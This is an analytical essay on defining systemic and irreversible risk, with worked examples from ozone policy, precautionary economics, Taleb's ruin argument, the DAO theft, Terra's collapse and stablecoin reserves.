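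Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, died in 2008. If a language community's essential function is to pass its language on to children at home, the Eyak community had failed long before then. Linguists had recorded her speech and compiled a dictionary, so people can still learn some Eyak, but they can't bring back a community that grew up speaking it.

These cases show that neither condition implies the other, but the leaking pipes suggest that the two are related in practice, since a loss of adaptive capacity can make repairable damage irreversible. A long delay can also use up the savings, skills and patience that people need to adapt. If the conditions are related in this way, events that meet both will be more common than multiplying their separate probabilities would indicate.

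### Technologies withdrawn after wide use

Leaded petrol and CFCs both became common around the world, and governments later ended almost all use of them. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

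Lead was phased out of petrol more slowly. Oil companies had added it since the 1920s to make engines run smoothly, although it poisons people. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converters, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. Other countries followed over the next decades. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

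In both cases people could replace one ingredient and keep the function, so drivers kept their cars and households kept their refrigerators. A refrigerator works just as well if the neighbours' refrigerators contain a different gas, so widespread use did much less to lock in CFCs than it does to lock in a keyboard layout or a railway gauge. Old equipment could stay in use until it wore out, while new equipment used the substitute.

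The politics were easier than usual too. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Electricity has none of these advantages, since no substitute would do what it does for people.

Withdrawing a technology does not always undo its effects. CFCs remain in the air for decades, and in a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. Removing lead from petrol does not reverse the brain damage that lead has already caused in children. The table places CFCs and leaded petrol in the reversible row, but some of their effects belong in the row above.

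### Objections to the definition

**Some irreversible changes are good.** Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Doctors recorded the last natural case in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Almost everyone hopes its eradication is irreversible.

The adaptation clause excludes this case, because eradication did not stop societies from doing anything essential. But it doesn't exclude every good change. The abolition of slavery was meant to be permanent, and it destroyed plantation economies that could not continue without forced labour. If an analyst chooses a plantation economy as the system and producing cheap cotton as its function, abolition meets all three clauses.

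The best reply is that the clauses describe a kind of change, and calling it a risk adds a judgement that the change is bad. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, says that a risk is a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so what counts as risky depends on the standard of evaluation. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a term for the opposite case, "existential eucatastrophe", which means an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

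**A system may survive even when many of its members die.** An empire can keep collecting taxes after a plague has killed half its subjects. The definition would then seem to miss the deaths, which are the most important thing about the plague.

Part of the answer is to look at more than one system. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. Colonial trade grew in the same period, but the epidemics helped to permanently destroy many Indigenous societies, which were systems too. An analyst can also count the survival of most members as part of a system's essential function, as most people would for a country. Even so, some terrible events will not count as systemic, such as a disaster that kills a million people but leaves every institution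 working. A system can also be lost without its people dying out, as when the community of Eyak speakers disappeared but their descendants survived.

Calling a function "essential" involves an unstated value judgement. Someone has to decide what a system is for, and may not be among the people who suffer when it fails. This is the most serious objection, and it has no complete answer.

Suppose the town with the leaking pipes has its full crew, and households in the valley have water until there are 200 leaks, but those on the hill lose pressure at 80. At 90 leaks, an engineer from the valley would correctly report that the network is working and that the crew can clear the leaks. The people on the hill, who agree with the engineer about every fact, already have no water and will have to wait about eight months for it, even if the crew works as fast as it can.

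Adding functions to the list can shrink the viability kernel but never enlarge it, so whoever writes the list partly decides how many changes count as dangerous. In Martin's lake, if managers insist on very clear water and farmers insist on using a lot of phosphorus, the kernel can be empty, so no state of the lake can satisfy both groups for long. Disagreement grows with the size of the system. For the whole Earth, Heitzig and colleagues mention two candidates for the set of desirable states. One is the states that meet agreed standards of living and environmental quality, such as human rights or the UN's development goals. The other is the states that resemble the natural conditions of roughly the last 12,000 years, to which human societies have adapted.

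An analyst can at least publish the chosen function and repeat the analysis with the functions that other groups would choose. If the verdict is the same each time, the disagreement about values makes no practical difference. For example, a complete loss of water would be a disaster by any group's standard. If the verdicts differ, the choice between them is political, and the analyst should not present it as a technical result. Repeating the analysis does not settle which groups an analyst has to consult, and future generations cannot take part.

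### How the definition compares with catastrophic and existential risk

A risk is globally catastrophic because of its scale, but researchers disagree about how large that scale has to be. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest a rough threshold of at least 10% of humanity dying, or more than 800 million people today. ÓhÉigeartaigh attributes to Bostrom and Milan Ćirković a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of the world's population, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

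Permanence makes a risk existential. Bostrom's definition covers both early extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential to develop well. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted by Bostrom, separates permanence from scale. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years.

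The working definition of systemic risk also includes irreversibility, but only over a stated period, and it applies to systems of any size. Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk therefore overlap but are not the same.

| Event | Systemic, by the working definition | Global catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fishery collapses for thirty years | Yes, for the towns that depend on it | No | No |
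| A pandemic kills 10% of humanity, but states keep working and soon recover | No, if the function is government and food supply | Yes | No |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity lives comfortably for ever but stops developing | Only if further development is an essential function | No | Yes, according to Bostrom |

The last row depends on what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve. Someone who thinks the purpose of civilisation is to keep people safe and well would see nothing wrong with this outcome. So the definition of existential risk also depends on a value judgement. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because even defining it requires people to judge how bad different outcomes are compared with extinction.

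Permanence is also hard to establish. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and looks likely to last. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, nobody alive at the time can be certain that one has happened, because the regime might fall. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event would be an existential catastrophe if it removed a large fraction of expected value, perhaps 50% or 90%. Say the regime has a 30% chance of falling, which would restore everything, and its survival would leave nothing of value. The takeover then destroys 70% of the expected value, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

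These probabilities could depend on what people know or on how things really are. In Greaves's example, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If the definition updates people's probabilities on each new event, their learning the truth would count as an existential catastrophe, even though it wouldn't change their prospects. Greaves prefers versions that place the catastrophe at the takeover, and the working definition should do the same. In the leaking network, the danger increased when half the crew retired, even if nobody noticed until an engineer did the calculation two years later.

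Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent also has to explain why people would fail to rebuild, since Bostrom notes that one might expect them to do so even after a complete collapse of civilisation. Arnscheidt and colleagues offer some possible reasons. Humanity has already used up most of the easily reached fossil fuels, which may have been essential to the first industrial revolution. Survivors might also live in groups too small or scattered to cooperate. On the other hand, they could take metal from ruined cities far more easily than earlier people could mine it. The evidence is thin on both sides, but the argument for permanent collapse has the same form as the repair crew example, because the collapse would remove what people need for recovery.

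### A simulation of several catastrophes at once

Existential catastrophe might also build up from smaller disasters, as some researchers fear for AI. Undheim's *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) tries to estimate how many it would take. The study uses 19 indicators of technology, society, ecology, health, the economy and government, and extends their past trends to 2075. It then applies five scenarios: a long boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms and a world war.

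When each scenario occurs separately, the world economy recovers within 25 years, even after a very severe catastrophe. But when several catastrophes strike close together around the middle of the 50-year period, a long depression follows, with no visible recovery within 25 years. If disasters interact modestly, three to five at about the same time put humanity on what the study calls a path towards extinction.

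Both results follow largely from the assumptions. Undheim modeled recovery on the Great Depression, assuming that the effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. For combined disasters, the model instead makes growth negative and allows only a minimal rebound. In the most extreme scenario, it also makes the decline up to 30% worse. The simulation therefore can't show that the world recovers from single disasters but not from clusters, because that difference is one of its assumptions.

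The single catastrophes are also often surprisingly mild. In most cases a shock slows growth without reversing it, and a "high" impact means a 50% change in the growth rate. An economy that slowed from 3% annual growth to 1.5% would still be 45% larger after 25 years. In the world war scenario, the problem is how quickly the economy recovers. Nuclear winter leaves it 80% below its 2025 level in 2070, yet it roughly regains that level by 2075, which would take growth of about 38% a year.

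The model measures effects on economic growth and leaves out deaths, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about extinction, which does not occur even in its worst scenario. The number of disasters required also varies within the study. It is "two or more" in the conclusion, but five to seven if each additional disaster doubles the damage.

It is still reasonable to expect clustered disasters to be harder to recover from, since each one can use up the help that the others require. To test this, a model would have to calculate recovery based on the workers, money and equipment left after each disaster. In the leaking network, for example, repair speed depends on crew size, so the model itself calculates whether the town recovers.

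## How irreversibility changes the case for acting, waiting or forbidding

Irreversibility can be a reason to hurry or to hold back. The town with the leaking pipes had to hurry, because after 1.6 years even its old crew could no longer have caught up. A town thinking of draining a marsh has reason to hold back, because it can still drain the marsh next year but can't easily restore it afterward.

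### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a benefit of delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this benefit, usually called quasi-option value, as the value of the information that people gain by waiting.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to approve a new pesticide. Approving it now earns 10 million euros in the first year. There is a 60% chance that it then turns out to be harmless, which earns another 60 million, and a 40% chance that it turns out to poison the groundwater, which costs 80 million.

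If the pesticide never breaks down, one year of use commits the country to whichever result follows. Approving it now is then worth 10 + 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 = 14 million, compared with zero for never approving it. But waiting is better than both if a year of laboratory tests would show whether the pesticide is harmless. The country would give up the first 10 million and then approve the pesticide only if it is safe, which is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36 million.

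Now suppose that the pesticide breaks down quickly, so farmers can stop after a year without any loss. Approving it now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 million, and the country should not wait. The odds are the same as before, and the better choice changes only because the country can now undo the approval.

Without the tests, approving the pesticide a year late would be worth only 4 million. Learning therefore adds 32 million to the value of waiting, and the wait costs 10 million, so the net gain is 22 million. Economists have used "quasi-option value" for both the 32 million and the 22 million. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses the term only for the 32 million and equates the 22 million with the option value that financial economists calculate. The 36 million value of waiting already includes the benefit of learning, so adding quasi-option value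 to it counts that benefit twice.

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the tests were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 22.4 million, and if they were right less than about 68% of the time, it would be worth less than approving at once. The case also depends on whether the product will still be available if the manufacturer might close during the wait. Waiting is still better as long as that probability is at least 39%.

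Waiting also helps only if the country can still prevent the damage by refusing later. Suppose a neighbour upstream may use the pesticide anyway, and any poison would reach the same groundwater and do the same 80 million of damage. If the neighbour is more than 69% likely to use it, the country does better by approving the pesticide now, because waiting costs a year of income and gives little protection. The two countries could avoid this problem by agreeing that both will wait.

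There is little evidence about how large the effect is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now rather than a year later was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

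### The ruin argument

Quasi-option value is finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors don't allow that trade-off for the worst harms. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues roughly as follows.

1. Some losses are ruin, meaning that the system can never recover from them. A gambler who has lost everything can't go on playing.
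2. Even a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough.
3. Ruin lasts for ever, so its cost is infinite, and no finite gain can outweigh any chance of it.
4. In a tightly connected world, some actions can cause harm that spreads everywhere. Experiments can't rule this out, and evidence from experience would come too late.
5. Nobody should therefore take such actions without near-certainty that they are safe, and the people who propose them have to provide the proof.

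If each trial carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Average gains can hide this risk. Suppose each trial a society survives makes it 5% richer. After 100 trials, the surviving societies are about 130 times as rich as at the start, and about 63% of societies are ruined. The average, counting the ruined ones as zero, is still about 48 times the starting wealth. An investor with shares in a thousand such societies might be happy with that average, but people have only one civilisation, and it would face a 63% chance of ruin.

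### Testing the premises

If any chance of ruin is treated as infinitely bad, there is no way to rank options that all carry some chance of it. Even a ban carries some, since the banned technology might have stopped a deadly pandemic. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, accepts something close to zero tolerance for risks to civilisation but objects to treating every permanent harm as infinite. Most of the changes that count as irreversible under the working definition do large but finite damage, which supports that objection.

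If the possible loss is finite, benefits can be weighed against it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, points out that the chance that research will lead to a discovery that saves many future lives can offset a small chance of catastrophe. It adds that no such benefit could make the risk itself negligible.

The second premise, like the fragile world hypothesis, fails if the risk falls fast enough. If the first trial carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later trial, the chance of surviving an endless series of trials is about 98%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1% divided by the number of the trial, ruin is eventually certain, but a society would still have an 87% chance of surviving a million trials. People can also stop running trials. Taleb and colleagues reply that whoever finds one such risk reasonable will find the next one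 reasonable too. This is a fair warning about habits, but a government could set a limit on the total risk it will ever accept and refuse further trials when it reaches that limit.

The meaning of "a 1% risk" also matters. Each trial may carry an independent 1% chance of being fatal, or experts may be 99% sure that the technology is harmless and fear that, if they are wrong, the first trial will be fatal. In the second case, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 99%.

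Taleb and colleagues compare a good safety record to surviving a round of Russian roulette, which is very weak evidence of safety. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% chance of ruin per trial. After 100 safe trials, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 27%. If the possible risk were only one in 10,000 per trial, the same record would leave that probability at almost 50%. Their warning is therefore right for very small risks, which people are also most tempted to repeat.

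The fourth premise, that harm spreads without limit, determines which technologies the argument covers. Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear power in small amounts, because an accident at one reactor stays fairly local. They also exempt vaccines. But they want severe limits on genetically modified (GM) crops, which can breed with wild plants and then can't be separated from them. By 2014 almost 90% of the corn grown in the United States was GM, so a hidden harm to health would reach nearly everyone.

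The risk consultant David Ropeik finds this reasoning sensible in the abstract but says it lacks evidence that GM crops could ruin the planet (*David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, Genetic Literacy Project). Another article on that site, *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), objects to treating GM organisms as one category. If that objection is right, regulators should judge each crop by its own traits.

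A change can also spread widely without causing total ruin. To ruin an ecosystem, a modified gene would have to survive in the wild and do serious harm there faster than other species could adjust. Resistance to a weedkiller, a common modification, gives a wild plant no advantage where nobody sprays. Taleb and colleagues say that analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic from how connected the system is, without knowing the details of the harm. That may establish the first clause of the working definition, but it gives little evidence for the other two.

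Even a society that cared only about avoiding ruin might have to take a risk of ruin. Suppose it faces a 0.2% chance of ruin each year from natural pandemics, and a new technology would halve this but has a one-off 1% chance of causing ruin itself. The technology would raise the society's chance of surviving a century from 82% to 90%. Taleb and colleagues distrust such interventions because they expect side effects. They would rather remove the cause of a threat than add something to fight it. This is good advice when the cause is a human activity, but some threats, such as asteroid strikes, have causes that nobody can remove.

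### Paying to keep an option open

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a milder rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, if a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend money or accept some other burden, such as a temporary restriction, to keep the "option" of preventing it later.

The right precaution depends on what happens by default. Waiting is the precaution with a new pesticide, but climate change requires action because emissions continue unless somebody reduces them. In his later essay, Sunstein cites Richard Posner, an American judge, who argued that modest emission cuts now would buy an option to slow or stop warming more cheaply in future.

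This rule is easier to accept than the ruin argument because it limits how much to pay to keep a decision open. In the pesticide example, the country should pay up to 22 million, on top of the 10 million it gives up, to keep its decision open for a year. But calculating that limit requires probabilities that regulators often don't have. Sunstein says only that the size of the premium depends on the details.

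Other versions of precaution specify what officials must find out but leave the choice to them. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires federal agencies to describe any irreversible commitment of resources before they act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes such procedures from rules for making decisions. The procedures avoid a problem that affects some of the rules. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that certain formal decision rules based on precaution conflict with other criteria of rational choice, even when nobody can assign probabilities or compare all the outcomes on one scale.

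### Irreversible costs on both sides

The main objection to any precautionary rule is that precautions also cause permanent losses. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, and a patient who dies while regulators study a drug can't benefit from its later approval. Sunstein accepts this and writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

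Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses pollution that builds up over time, where people may want to pollute less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model in which Kolstad found that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if controls involve no sunk costs. If some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty can be a reason to pollute either more or less at first.

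Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably, and a government can pay once to end emissions for good. If the future were certain, it should pay as soon as the benefits matched the cost. With uncertainty, the benefits must first reach γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ = r

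Here r is the interest rate, α is the trend in the harm and σ is the size of its random swings. With r at 4%, no trend and swings of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the expected benefits are twice the cost. With swings of 40%, it should wait until the expected benefits are 3.7 times the cost.

This basic version favours delay partly because of its assumptions. It assumes that the government can't abandon the policy if the harm turns out to be small. It also assumes that each extra unit of pollution does the same damage however much has already built up, so waiting never brings the system closer to a tipping point. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) finds that early action gains an option value as long as there is some chance of running into the irreversibility of climate change. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*,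 notes that the economic effect is often larger than the environmental one, and re-examines that result for damage with an avoidable tipping point. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to act early or late.

Companies seem to hold back from commitments when they are unsure about policy. Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Climate Investment Irreversibility* that firms generally respond to carbon prices with changes they can reverse, such as buying from different suppliers. They make more lasting commitments, such as joint ventures, where carbon pricing is stricter or politics more stable. A government that keeps its own policy easy to reverse may therefore discourage the long-term investments it wants.

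The dispute over GM crops shows how much harm delay could do. Golden Rice contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A can blind or kill children. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a review of the debate, describes a group of 17 articles that blame opponents for preventable deaths and blindness. In Reason, one of Taleb's critics argues that banning GM crops would itself be a great moral wrong. Taleb and colleagues answer that vitamin supplements and better farm policy could do the same job without the risk. That answer works only if children actually receive the supplements in the meantime, so the harm from delay depends on whether they do.

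The pesticide example can include such costs. If using the pesticide in the first year were worth more than 32 million instead of 10 million, for example because it prevented a famine, the country should approve it at once even though the decision is permanent.

### Which policy addresses which clause

Regulators can do more than approve or refuse a technology. The table compares several options for the permanent version of the pesticide. The last column gives each option's value in millions of euros, before subtracting any cost of preparing the safeguards.

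| Policy | Clause of the working definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now without safeguards | None | 14 |
| Forbid | All three, by preventing the change | 0 |
| Delay for a year of tests | None directly; adaptation, if people use the time to prepare | 36 |
| Start with 10% of farms, if only use reveals the harm | Whole system | 33.8 |
| Develop a way to remove the pesticide without loss | Irreversibility | 46 |
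| Build a second water supply that cuts the loss from 80 to 20 | Adaptation | 38 |

A ban makes most sense when it can be enforced and even a small trial could cause extreme harm. A ban can usually be lifted later, but a long one may itself become hard to reverse as companies close and specialists retire. Manheim compares technological development with a robot that searches unfamiliar ground for rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, but if it never explores, it misses any rewards it might have found.

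Delay also helps when a change is dangerous because of its speed, like the rising sea in the coastal town, but only if people use the extra time to adapt.

A staged rollout is most useful when people can learn only by using the technology. In that case the country learns nothing from a year of waiting, while a trial on a tenth of the farms earns 1 million and risks a loss of only 8 million. The weakness is that harm may take time to appear. *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019) models decisions in which each step produces information gradually. If use starts at 1% of farms and doubles every year, and the poison takes five years to show up, 32% of farms will be using the pesticide when it does, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Regulators would have to hold each stage for at least as long as the harm takes to appear. Small trials also offer little protection against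 something that reproduces, and they can miss effects that arise only at full scale.

Paying for the ability to reverse a decision is worthwhile only if it costs less than the alternatives. Since waiting for the tests is worth 36 million, the country should pay at most 10 million in advance for a perfect method of removing the pesticide. If it pays only when the pesticide proves harmful, the limit rises to 25 million. The method also needs practice and upkeep, or people may forget how to use it, as they forgot how to make Fogbank. Even then, as with CFCs, it may not undo harm already done.

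People can build adaptive capacity without predicting the exact harm. A second water supply would help after a drought, an earthquake or a poisoning. The OECD's *Strategies to Govern Systemic Risks* recommends that governments identify the most critical parts of their infrastructure, encourage operators to invest in resilience, and keep revising their plans as they learn. It also describes a proposed tax on financial transactions, proportional to the systemic risk each one adds. The tax would instead address the first clause, by changing the network through which failures spread.

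Preparation can make people careless, as the coastal town's sea wall did. It also can't help against a change that would kill everyone who might adapt, and the case for forbidding is strongest for such changes.

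## Blockchain and 5G tested against the definition

Neither blockchain nor 5G currently meets all three clauses of the working definition. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers share and no single owner can edit. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, which operators began opening to the public in 2019. People call blockchain irreversible because its records are hard to erase. They call 5G irreversible because many other services may come to depend on it, or because they fear its radio waves do lasting harm to health.

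For blockchain, the system to test is a country's financial system, whose essential functions are making payments and allocating capital. Blockchain's most important link to that system is the stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. For 5G, the system to test is a country's communications system, which must carry emergency calls, payments and the signals that other services need.

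| | Affects the whole system | Cannot be undone in time at a bearable cost | Exceeds what the system can adjust to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Not yet, though a run on large stablecoins could reach the market for government debt | Often true of a single transaction, but not of the effects on finance so far | No |
| 5G | Yes, one fault can disable a national network | No, if a country has several years to replace the equipment | Not so far, since even severe mobile outages have ended within about a week |

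### Why a ledger entry is hard to reverse

The computers that run a blockchain group transactions into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of that block. Someone who changes an old payment therefore has to rebuild every later block as well, or the codes will no longer match.

On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, rebuilding takes a great deal of computing. Computers compete to solve a puzzle for each new block, and the network accepts the version of history that took the most work. If an attacker has a share q of the computing power, with q below one half, and starts z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

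(q/(1 − q))^z

Six blocks take about an hour on Bitcoin. From six blocks behind, the chances are as follows.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of catching up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

A ledger entry is irreversible under the working definition because reversing it costs more than almost anyone can pay. The cost is lower on small networks. In August 2020, attackers gathered enough computing power to rewrite thousands of blocks on the Ethereum Classic blockchain and spend the same coins twice.

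A blockchain can keep a permanent record of a payment whose effects are later reversed. If a customer pays a shop twice by mistake, the shop can send the money back, and the ledger will show both the mistaken payment and the refund. A theft victim may lose the money for good, but everyone else can go on paying and borrowing as before. Publishing a medical record on the ledger would harm the patient irreversibly, since no later entry could make it secret again, but it would not stop a financial system from working.

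### The DAO theft

In 2016 the users of Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, overrode their own ledger. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum as a computer program, without managers. More than 11,000 people had invested about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

Because of a bug, the program sent ether to withdrawing investors before updating their balances. On 17 June an attacker used a second program that responded to each payment by triggering another withdrawal before The DAO had recorded the last one. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly 50 to 60 million dollars.

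The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software that would move the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll, about 87% of votes, weighted by holdings, favoured the change, although holders of only around 5% of all ether voted. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. A minority objected that nobody should change a ledger by vote, and kept running the old version. That version became Ethereum Classic, the blockchain whose history attackers rewrote in 2020.

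The new software changed who held the money, much as a court might, but anyone can still find the theft in Ethereum's records. Users don't always agree to such a change. In November 2017 someone accidentally deleted a piece of shared code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets needed, which froze about 514,000 ether, worth some $150 million. The following April, voters rejected a proposal to release the ether, with 55% against.

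The frozen sum was larger than the stolen one, and recovering it would not have meant taking money from a thief. But by then Ethereum was worth roughly twenty times as much, and more people had a stake in the principle that nobody changes the ledger. The two cases fit Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to change as more comes to depend on it, but they are too few to establish a rule.

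### The collapse of Terra

The DAO's investors got their money back because the attacker had to wait. No such delay protected holders of TerraUSD, a stablecoin that collapsed in May 2022.

Most stablecoin issuers hold a dollar of reserves for every token. TerraUSD relied instead on a second token, Luna, whose price could move freely. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it and sell the Luna for a 2-cent profit, and their purchases would push TerraUSD's price back up.

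This worked only while people wanted Luna. If investors value all existing Luna at $20 billion and holders swap 5 billion TerraUSD for new Luna, the same total value is spread over more tokens, so the price of each falls by 20%. If fear has already cut the total value to $5 billion, the same swap halves the price. The next swap then has to create twice as many tokens per dollar, which frightens more people into leaving.

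At the start of May, about 18 billion TerraUSD were in circulation. Holders had deposited roughly three quarters of them with Anchor, a lending service that paid interest of almost 20% a year. Large withdrawals began on 7 May. In about a week, the number of Luna tokens rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and their price fell almost to zero. Terra's backers spent most of their reserve of about 3 billion dollars trying to stop the run. US prosecutors later put investors' losses at 40 billion dollars.

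The failure spread quickly through the crypto industry. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had invested in Luna, collapsed in June and could not repay its lenders. Two large crypto lenders, Celsius and Voyager, filed for bankruptcy in July. Tether, the largest stablecoin, briefly traded at about 95 cents, and its issuer paid out around 10 billion dollars in two weeks.

Ahmed and Aldasoro (2025), in *Stablecoins and safe asset prices*, found that Terra's collapse in 2022 moved crypto markets and stablecoin flows but had minimal correlation with broader financial conditions. They found the same for the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX later that year.

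The collapse met all three clauses of the definition if the system is Terra itself. It destroyed the whole arrangement, which could not adapt, and a new version of Luna launched two weeks later did not restore the holders' savings. The collapse met none of the clauses if the system is a country's finances. This is only partly reassuring, because Terra held few assets that ordinary investors also held, whereas the largest stablecoins now hold a great many.

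### Stablecoins and government debt

Stablecoin issuers invest much of their customers' money in US Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government of a year or less. According to Ahmed and Aldasoro, issuers held $153 billion of these bills in December 2025, more than some major foreign investors. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) warns that a run on the two largest stablecoins, Tether and USDC, could force a fire sale of their reserves and disrupt the Treasury market. That market matters because banks, companies and governments worldwide keep cash safe in Treasury bills, and many other interest rates follow the rates on these bills.

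Ahmed and Aldasoro used daily data from January 2021 to March 2025 to measure how much stablecoins already affect the price of Treasury bills. Interest rates also influence demand for stablecoins, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore looked at movements in crypto prices that were unrelated to shares, bonds, exchange rates or commodities. These movements bring money into stablecoins but have no other obvious way to affect Treasury bills.

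One study found that an inflow of 3.5 billion dollars lowers the interest rate on three-month bills by 0.025 to 0.035 percentage points. The effect is 0.05 to 0.08 points when bills are scarce and too small to detect when they are plentiful.

To estimate roughly what a run might do, suppose that sales raise rates as much as purchases lower them, in proportion to the amount sold. If issuers sold all 153 billion dollars of bills at once, rates would rise by about 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. A three-month bill would lose only about a quarter of that in price, so issuers would get at least 99.6 cents for each dollar of bills. The bank in the earlier example was in far more danger because it had to sell its loans at 80 cents on the dollar.

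Ahmed and Aldasoro point out that their data come mostly from a growing market and probably understate the damage from a fire sale. But the US Federal Reserve could step in, as it did in March and April 2020, when it bought more than a trillion dollars of Treasury securities to end a panic. That is several times what the issuers hold now. So a run could affect the whole system without doing irreversible damage to it.

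Stress at banks can also spread to stablecoins. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held 3.3 billion dollars of the USDC issuer's money, about 8% of the coin's reserves. USDC fell to about 88 cents, less than the reserves per coin would have been worth if the whole deposit had been lost. Within three days the US authorities had guaranteed the bank's deposits and USDC was back near a dollar. *Euro stablecoins and their potential effect on sovereign bond markets* (Born, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in EU rules that require certain issuers to keep part of their reserves as bank deposits. The deposits reduce the need to sell bonds in a run but could pass the stress on to the banks.

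A run is harder to manage when it crosses borders. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, published a note on this in October 2026. Swissinfo's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos soberanos* (2026) reports the FSB's concern that issuers do not know who holds their coins or where people will ask for their money back. Suppose a company has issued 8 billion dollars of a coin outside the EU and 2 billion inside it, with separate reserves for each. The coins are identical, so if holders redeem 3 billion at the EU branch, its reserves will be 1 billion short until money arrives from abroad.

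Regulators have begun to respond. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares stablecoin rules in six jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, in its annual report. According to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), all six require issuers to hold full reserves and repay at face value. Britain has proposed that issuers of large sterling stablecoins keep at least 40% of their reserves at the central bank, where they could get cash without selling assets.

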